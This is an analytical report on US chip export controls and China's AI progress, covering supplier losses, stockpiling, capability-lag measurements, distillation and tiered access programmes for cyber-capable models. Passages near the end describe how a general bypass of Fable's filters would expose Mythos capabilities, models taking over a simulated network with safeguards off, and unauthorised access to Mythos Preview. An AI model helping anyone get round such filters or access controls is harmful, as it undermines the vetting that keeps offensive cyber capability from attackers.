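*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examines what happens to American companies when BIS restricts sales to their Chinese customers. It covers the Entity List and two smaller BIS lists of foreign buyers. In the 20 days after a customer was listed, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% further than standard market models would predict. This extra decline was worth $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156.

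The suppliers' accounts partly justify the drop. Compared with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, their revenue fell by 8.6%, their workforce by 6.6%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its average level. Banks gave them smaller term loans at higher interest margins and for shorter periods. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests the suppliers cut jobs but kept investing.

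Crosignani and colleagues also found that suppliers pulled back from Chinese customers that were not on any list. The suppliers ended 50–75% more of these relationships than they otherwise would have, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one, or that BIS would list it next. A listing can therefore deny Chinese firms more than the law requires. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries.

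The $130 billion is a fall in the suppliers' total market value, not an annual loss. It was calculated by multiplying the average fall by the number of suppliers. The study covers all industries, and its company accounts end in 2022, so it can show very little about the chip controls of October 2022. In analysing the accounts, Crosignani and colleagues excluded 17 suppliers whose share prices had reacted more to a later listing of the same customer than to the first. Including them gives similar but noisier results.

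Other data suggest that such losses also occur outside trade with China. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that American firms affected by the 2014 controls on exports to Russia also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, also from late 2024, provides the most reassuring evidence for supporters of the controls. It groups the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares by whether their executives told investors that a control had affected them, and compares research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after each control.

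One study found that affected and unaffected companies both increased research spending by about 30% after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others. Patents take 18 months to become public, so the study has no patent figures for that period. It found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation.

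The controls are unlikely to have caused the extra research. They targeted AI chips and the tools to make them, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. CSIS acknowledges this, and adds that government subsidies, strong market positions and continued access to the best customers may have protected research budgets. Without the controls, spending might have risen by more than 68%. The sample includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it omits any that had dropped out because of the controls. The study reports no tests of statistical significance.

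The New York Fed and CSIS results can both be right. A company can lose sales, share value and staff while protecting its research, especially if it expects demand from elsewhere to replace China's. The New York Fed's finding that capital spending held up fits this. The studies also cover different companies and periods. The New York Fed's accounts end in 2022, while CSIS's figures for the October 2022 controls include the next two years, when worldwide demand for AI chips more than made up for lost Chinese orders at some firms.

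Lost sales could still reduce research later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarises another CSIS paper, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, which warns that Chinese firms will "design out" American parts, reducing the revenue that pays for American research. Critics make a similar argument, citing the losses of US satellite makers after 1999. Bonnet and colleagues cite a study that found less innovation among American suppliers of controlled products. The firms in CSIS's sample may have been too successful, and the period it studied too short, to reveal such an effect.

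CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead* replies to a co-author of the New York Fed study. It accepts that controls reduce profits but argues that American firms' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On that view, the surge in European and Japanese tool sales should worry Washington more than the $130 billion, because those sales took market share from American firms while China still got equipment.

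### Buying tools before the rules arrive

Buyers who expect a new control have a reason to stock up before it takes effect. In December 2023, China's imports of chipmaking equipment were nearly double those of a year earlier. Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy what they still could, because the Netherlands and Japan had introduced their own controls during 2023 and the US government had said since 2022 that it would update its rules every year.

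In July 2024, the chief executives of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the tools they already had. A Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling a month later. CSIS concludes that many of the tools had probably not been installed yet.

A stockpile of tools is more useful than a stockpile of chips, because each tool can make chips for years. Chinese firms also bought spare parts, which reduces the effect of a later ban on maintenance supplies. Most of the new equipment was for older generations of chips, but CSIS expects Chinese firms to try to use some of the more versatile machines on advanced production lines. A control on tools therefore starts to restrict output only some time after it takes legal effect, and each announcement of stricter rules to come probably adds to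 the delay.

Stockpiling also distorts the figures for Chinese self-sufficiency. CSIS put Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought in 2023 at 9.6%, while the research firm Bernstein put it at about 15%. Imports were unusually high that year, so Chinese firms could sell many more tools and still have a small share.

The opposite can happen with AI chips. Suppose Chinese firms make 20 chips a year and China imports 80. If imports fall to 20, the domestic share rises from 20% to 50%, even though Chinese firms make no more chips than before. TrendForce's projection of a 50% domestic share in 2026 may partly reflect this, since official H20 exports had stopped and Beijing was keeping out most H200s. Huawei does plan to increase output, but market share is a poor measure of that increase.

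### Whether China would have localised anyway

CSIS argues that China had decided to replace foreign technology long before the export controls, which critics say push Chinese firms to do so sooner. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nanometre chips by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for the more advanced 20–14 nanometre chips by 2025, and to build their own EUV machines by 2030.

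China's state funding for chipmaking also began before the 2022 controls. According to Bonnet and colleagues, the national chip investment fund allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. The toolmaker Naura alone received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. China's share of world chip production rose sharply in 2023, and Bonnet and colleagues think the increase plausibly came from factories that these programmes had paid for.

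This shows that China would have localised to some extent without the controls, but not that it would have done so as quickly. CSIS's own evidence includes a case that supports the critics, in which the threat of controls was enough to change what a company bought. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American control applied to YMTC yet, but it had seen ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, lose access to American chips in 2018.

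According to CSIS, export controls gave Chinese firms more reason to develop their own chipmaking tools but also made it harder to do so. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese customers, helped them plan factories and sometimes developed advanced manufacturing processes for them under contract. The later controls cut off much of that help for advanced chips and stopped Chinese toolmakers from legally buying American components.

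Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers is at least consistent with this. It grew very quickly from 2015, before most of the controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If controls had set off a boom in Chinese toolmaking, growth should have sped up. However, stockpiled imports may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese tools, and the figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts.

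### Older chips and the most advanced ones

The speed of substitution depends heavily on the product. Chinese toolmakers sell almost entirely to factories making older chips, usually defined as 28 nanometres or larger. Those chips go into cars, appliances and industrial machines, and the US controls mostly do not restrict them. CSIS's earlier paper on China's localisation drive also found the clearest progress in this segment. Industry sources say Chinese tools for these chips have become more competitive with foreign ones.

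The most advanced products are much harder to replace. In September 2024 Bernstein expected China to beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS infers from Bernstein's review that technical and market complexity predicts Chinese progress better than export controls do. China came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing equipment without American controls to spur it. Naura makes both solar and chip tools, but solar tools are much easier to make.

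A Chinese firm that replaces a foreign supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may still get a part that is several years behind, though the gap is narrowing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese producers were already making HBM2 and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. Nvidia's H100 used HBM3 in 2022.

Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese firms on the BIS lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. But supplier counts can miss differences in supplier quality, because a maker of older memory counts the same as the world leader. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found much more damage in company accounts from 2012 to 2024. Entity List designation reduced a Chinese firm's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and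 its workforce by 33%, though it didn't significantly affect the firm's solvency.

Those losses suggest that the new suppliers were poor replacements for the old ones. But the losses may overstate the harm, because Albertson and colleagues could not systematically see whether listed firms moved business to new companies that weren't on the list. If firms did this, some of the revenue they appear to have lost went to those new companies.

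### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A rising Chinese market share could result from either export controls or China's general industrial policy. A better test would compare controlled products with similar ones that BIS nearly controlled. Industrial policy would benefit both groups, but Chinese buyers would lose access to American supplies only for the controlled products.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on goods with possible military uses. BIS had proposed to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped ones. Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell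 by 55.4%, so foreign substitutes did not make up for the loss.

The firms that lost supplies increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before. Most of the importers' extra innovation came from firms the state did not own, so state funding is a less likely explanation. This is the strongest evidence that a control can cause innovation.

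This evidence doesn't show that the present controls speed up China's progress in advanced chips. Firms can file more patents without producing anything as good as the product they lost access to. The choice of excluded categories also wasn't random, because BIS considered their military value, how much of them the United States exported and whether other countries sold them. Most of the 2007 products were probably easier to replace than an EUV machine.

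Patent data from the recent dispute are less clear. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares restricted and unrestricted technology fields. Among applications to China's patent office, only those from the United States fell significantly, by 12% to 40%. Chinese applicants did not significantly reduce their filings at home, but that is much weaker evidence of substitution than the surge that Liu and colleagues found after 2007.

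Repeating the 2007 comparison for today's controls would require production figures for each generation of chip, including each factory's yield of usable chips. If the critics are right, Chinese output of controlled products should grow faster than output of equally difficult products that remain freely available. If China would have localised anyway, output of both should grow at similar rates, or more slowly for controlled products because of the lost foreign help. This test could still miss part of the effect, because fear of future controls may also speed up substitution for uncontrolled products. YMTC, for example, replaced American technology before any significant control applied to it.

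For now, there is good evidence that controls make Chinese firms try harder, but only weak evidence that this effort has led to advanced chips sooner, because nobody has published the production data needed to check.

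## Measured gaps between models

Few outsiders can see inside China's chip factories, but anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. Research groups and the American and British governments now do this regularly. They usually report how many months behind Chinese developers are, a measure called the capability lag.

### Turning test scores into months

To compute a lag, testers first put all the models on one scale. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, assuming that:

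chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's scale, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro completes half the time.

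Testers then look up when American models were at the Chinese model's level, and the measured gap depends heavily on how they define that date. Epoch AI's index gives a score of 151.6 to Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top American score to 153.5 that November. The gap is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6, and five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to score higher.

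Epoch AI counts in the second way and CAISI's comparisons with named models count in the first, so their figures may differ partly because they define the lag differently. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so the average over all days is longer than the lag on release days.

### The newest measurements

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and the longest was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

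Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The highest-scoring open-weight models in its data are Chinese. The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule, under which an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. If the open model's central score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. Closed models scored an average of 8 points higher, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

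CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (now called Z.ai), on cyberattack skills alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the two models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, and says future open models may not repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that it saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

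GLM-5.2 is a useful case because many people measured it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for overall and cyber ability and quotes the developer's claim about coding. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) computed a lag from the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| What was measured | American model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 at release |
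| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, by the developer's own account | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tests, US government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, UK government | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Overall ability, US government | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks, UK government | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

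### Why the benchmark changes the answer

Some tests have become too easy to separate the models. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Mythos Preview 95%. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. An index that relies heavily on such easy tests will show a small gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, but this figure is hard to interpret because a 3% difference in score can represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on the test.

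PortBench is also private, so developers can't tune their models to it. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, found a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some testers use outside hosting companies that run the open models badly. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running them on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

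CAISI isn't neutral, since one of its tasks is to advance American leadership in AI. But its estimate that GLM-5.2 lags by four months in cyber skills agrees with the British result, and is smaller than the lag it found in the Chinese model's overall ability.

All these lags are differences between release dates, and American developers don't always release their best models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, for example. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its figure may be too low.

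Rankings also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was third in the Artificial Analysis ranking in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because several American companies had released new models.

Four to eight months seems a fair summary of these measured gaps for mid-2026. The delay formula gives seven months to two years for a tenfold shortage of compute, so the measured gaps are near or below the bottom of that range.

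### Signs of shortage outside the tests

A developer can run a benchmark on a few dozen chips, so a shortage should appear first in experiments, release dates and customer service.

There is some evidence of all three. DeepSeek's founder called chip bans the company's main problem, though a developer may have its own reasons for saying so. The rationing of access to R1 is better evidence, because DeepSeek lost customers by it just when people around the world wanted to try its product. The company also lost time on R2 when it tried and failed to train the model on Huawei's chips.

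Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas. She considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the binding limit on Chinese computing power. China has abundant electricity, but that can't make up for the shortage of chips and memory.

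*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) relays press reports that Zhipu delayed releases after the rules on renting chips tightened, and that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months. The article appeared eight days after the November rental rule took effect, and data centres already over the limit have until February to get a licence. So if the rule did cause the delay, it was probably by making suppliers cautious.

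Training runs are smaller too. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimates that the American company xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 60 times as much, to train Grok 3, which was released almost a year earlier. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless scored higher than Grok 3.

A lack of money may also explain small runs. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. All of that would have bought 4,200 H100s at the $25,000 each that smugglers' customers paid. Zhipu has since raised capital on the stock market, but it would have had a small cluster in 2025 under any export rules.

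### What a small gap can mean

The lag of four to eight months doesn't measure how far the controls delayed China. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up, or been just as far behind for other reasons. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

Neither Meta nor the French company Mistral faced a ban on buying chips, but both released models that scored lower in Epoch AI's data than a DeepSeek model from March 2025. The DeepSeek model scored 137, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored about 133 and Mistral Medium 3, released in May, scored 135. So a developer with unrestricted access to chips can still trail a restricted one. This rough comparison is little help in estimating how good DeepSeek's models would have been with more chips.

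The trends don't settle whether a small gap means the controls failed, because they differ between measures. The British cyber lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months before October 2025 to four in 2026, but that is a small change for such a noisy measure. Epoch AI's index also can't show how either period compares with the years before the controls, because it begins in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule.

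Another possibility is that Chinese developers needed less compute because their methods were better. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the $5.6 million figure, came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of its training compute. That saving is what you would expect if better methods cut compute needs 2.8-fold a year, close to the usual estimate of threefold for the whole industry. DeepSeek-V3 also scored about seven points higher than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend, but there is no sign in this comparison that the chip shortage made DeepSeek save compute much faster than everyone else.

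Some later models caught up too quickly for this explanation. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index after three months, with an estimated eighth of the compute. If both companies had started with equally good methods, DeepSeek would have needed about 14 months to make up an eightfold shortage if its methods became six times as efficient each year, or nine months if they became 16 times as efficient. Anthropic may have spent compute on abilities that the index doesn't measure, or DeepSeek may have had help from other people's work.

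Published research helps trailing developers catch up, but it seems to help them copy new methods faster than match scale. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, whose advantage was largely its size. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, though R1 did not fully catch up. If so, chip controls would protect a lead that comes from large training runs better than one that comes from a new idea. However, these are only two cases, and the open model that matched GPT-4 was American.

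### Distillation

Distillation can pass on a leading developer's capabilities even when that developer publishes nothing. Another developer sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It still has to pay for a base model and for the questions, but it avoids much of the trial and error the leader needed to get those answers. Chip controls don't affect this, because the expensive computing happens in the leader's data centres.

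The American government says that Chinese developers do this on a large scale. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused them of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply training data. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't assess all its evidence.

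*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on two cyberattack tests, though it had been close to the top on general tests. In the first, the model had to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, which the leading American models managed on 20 of the 41. In the second, a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

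The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would produce this pattern. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general skills but few attacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

The argument has two problems. First, GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, since CAISI found it closer to the American frontier on cyber skills than overall. Second, Moonshot had little time to distill Fable 5. Because of the government's shutdown order in June, Anthropic had offered the model to the public for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used that time to improve a nearly finished model, or could have distilled earlier Claude models for much longer, but Fable 5 alone is unlikely to explain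 most of what Kimi K3 can do.

A developer can only distil a model it can query, a limit that doesn't apply to ordinary efficiency gains. If distillation explains most of China's progress, Chinese models should stay a few months behind and fall further behind when American companies block suspicious accounts or keep their best models private. Ahmed lists American defences against distillation among the reasons the gap may now widen. The new rental rule came into force at around the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 wouldn't show whether the defences or the rule had caused it.

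Finally, the developers may have obtained the restricted chips. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, and hardware traces in published weights connect several 2026 models, including some of Moonshot's, with the Blackwell generation. In those cases, a small gap would be evidence about enforcement or the freedom to rent chips abroad, but not much evidence about what happens when developers can't get the chips. However, the newest Zhipu model whose traces the study could read still matched the older Hopper generation, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release.

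These explanations can all be true of the same model. A developer can train a model on a few thousand Blackwell chips, use published methods and finish by training it on answers copied from Claude. The model's test scores would not show how much each of these contributed.

### How each side uses the same models

Critics and supporters of the controls have been able to fit every major Chinese release into their existing views. In early 2025, critics credited DeepSeek's success to chip scarcity, while supporters attributed it to loopholes in the controls. Later that year, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. But it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests, by up to 53%. The lower price could reflect efficient use of scarce chips or a low profit margin.

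Kimi K3 set off a similar argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the release with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week later, the two government institutes published its poor cyber results. For critics, Kimi K3 shows that years of controls failed to keep a Chinese company from the top of the rankings. Supporters can point to the cyber results as evidence of a lead worth protecting, and to the allegations about chips and distillation as reasons to enforce the rules better.

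Qian met people in Washington who wanted stricter chip controls and more action against distillation to put the United States further ahead. None of them could tell her how far ahead would be enough. Without such a number, no measured lag could show that the controls had succeeded.

### The study that is missing

Economists used the 2007 export rule to estimate effects on patents, but nobody appears to have published a similar study that uses a change in the chip rules to estimate the effect on Chinese models. Most past changes are poor candidates. Washington halted H20 sales in 2025 but promised about three months later to reverse the halt. That is roughly the length of one training run, and developers had chips in stock. The January 2026 relaxation brought few chips because Beijing held up purchases.

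The November 2026 rental rule is more promising, because it should hurt developers that rent chips abroad more than those that own them at home. A researcher could rank Chinese developers by the share of their compute that came from foreign data centres before the rule, then see whether the most dependent ones improved more slowly afterwards. Progress should be measured by each model's score on a fixed set of private tests rather than by the lag in months, which also changes whenever an American company releases a model. Data on training compute, time between releases and limits on customers' use would help show whether limited access to chips caused any slowdown.

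The study would have to cover at least a year after the February 2027 deadline to include models planned and trained under the new rule. It would have to account for which developers had relied on distillation, in case American defences against distillation hurt the same companies. It would compare only about ten developers, so one unusually good model could change the result. The ranking would be the hardest part, because the big American cloud companies won't say how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

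## Escrowed access in practice

Escrowed access takes over from export controls and compute caps once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Shevlane, who first set out the idea in 2022, recommended offering such a model as a cloud service because that gives the developer the most control over how people use it. There were only a few early examples then. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were each running programmes with several levels of access, and most of the evidence about how escrow works comes from the companies themselves.

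### Forms of custody

In the most common form of escrowed access, the developer is the custodian. It keeps control of the weights, checks who applicants are and what they want to do, temporarily stores prompts and answers to look for abuse, and closes the accounts of users who break the terms.

A stricter version gives customers only the model's finished work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it for an attack program. A list of unpatched flaws could still help an attacker, so the custodian has to make sure customers scan only their own code.

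A cloud provider that rents out chips is the custodian of computing power rather than of a model. It can check who owns the customer, and it already records the chips and hours it bills for. It ends access by cutting off the servers, but it can't recover a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

Several parties can share custody of a model or dataset by encrypting it and splitting the key into shares, one for each party. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can rebuild the key, but two can learn nothing about it. If an intruder has a 10% chance of robbing each holder, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least three shares is under 1%, compared with 10% for a key held by a single custodian. However, any three holders can also block a release by refusing to take part. An American key-escrow plan of the 1990s split encryption keys between two agencies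 in a similar way.

Shared custody of a decryption key suits one-off decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights or give a laboratory a dangerous biological dataset. It suits daily use less well, because whoever runs the model has to decrypt it and then holds a working copy. No leading AI developer appears to have split the key to its weights in this way. The closest arrangement in use is joint approval, in which Anthropic and the US government review applicants for the company's highest level of cyber access.

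Biological tools can be offered in tiers too. Anthropic gives the public a version of its best model with biology filters, and life scientists approved through its Life Sciences Verification Program can use a less restricted version. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen the biology filters. These tiers only work for models that outsiders can't easily replace. CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and anyone who runs an open model can bypass its filters. Narrow tools such as protein-structure programs take so little compute to train that a group refused access could build its own if it had the data. For those tools, it may make more sense to put the training data in escrow than the model.

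| Form | Custodian | What the custodian checks | What it logs | How access ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model | Developer | Identity, purpose and account security | Prompts and answers | Developer closes the account |
| Finished work only | Developer, sometimes with a partner company | Ownership of the code, or design of the partner's product | Scans and their results | Developer or partner stops the service |
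| Rented compute | Cloud provider | Customer's ownership and headquarters | Chips, hours and payments | Provider cuts off the servers |
| Shared key | Several key holders | Conditions agreed in advance | Each holder's decision | It can't end once a copy is out |
| Tiered biological tools | Developer | Whether the applicant is a genuine researcher | Prompts and answers | Developer moves the user to a lower tier |

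### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a small group, in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

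By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

On 9 June Anthropic began releasing one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while the public got Fable 5, which has filters that block or limit risky work. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Fable 5's filters avoided part of this problem by blocking cyber work that could serve either attack or defence, which removed the need to tell attackers from defenders.

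Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the filters barely reduced performance on that test. But because the model is shared, anyone who found a general way around Fable's filters would have most of Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic judged in June that breaking the cyber filters was extremely difficult but not impossible. It expects somebody to find a general bypass eventually, so it tries to make one expensive to develop and quick to detect.

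In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to many more security workers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. Individuals can join the lowest by providing a government photo ID, a description of their security work and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must prove they are registered businesses and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days.

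Offensive testing requires more evidence. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Members must also have passed background checks and use devices their organisation controls. However, applicants attest to most of these controls themselves, which is a weaker check than an inspection.

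Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor safety, though some approved customers are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users in one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform lose access until it is back within the limit.

### OpenAI's programmes

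OpenAI admitted more people earlier but kept its newest models more tightly restricted. In April 2026 it announced that it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Members could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI also gave the model to the American and British government testers.

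The programme is now called Daybreak. Its two tiers, Blue and Red, mostly change how often OpenAI's models refuse. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, refuses less often only for organisations approved for Red and for Blue users who work in them. Other Blue users get its standard cyber safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, requires Red approval in every case. OpenAI requires a further approval for its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model, which developers can reach only from internet addresses on an approved list.

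| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Decision usually within two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems in order to test them | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Up to 25 users; joint review with the US government |
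| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals from older and smaller models | Normally no change for the Astra models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

OpenAI reports fewer results. Its engineers used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google patched, and three critical ones in a popular database that OpenAI didn't name, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some requests even from approved users, including requests to search a live system for weak points.

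A December test by AISI shows the capabilities that these limits withhold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, and its median cost was $168.

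The test probably overstates the danger to a well-defended company. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Still, an attacker could afford many attempts at $168 each. Without OpenAI's safeguards, anyone with an account could use that ability.

### An early lapse and a government shutdown

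Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a small group from a private online forum that had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access two weeks after the launch, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating.

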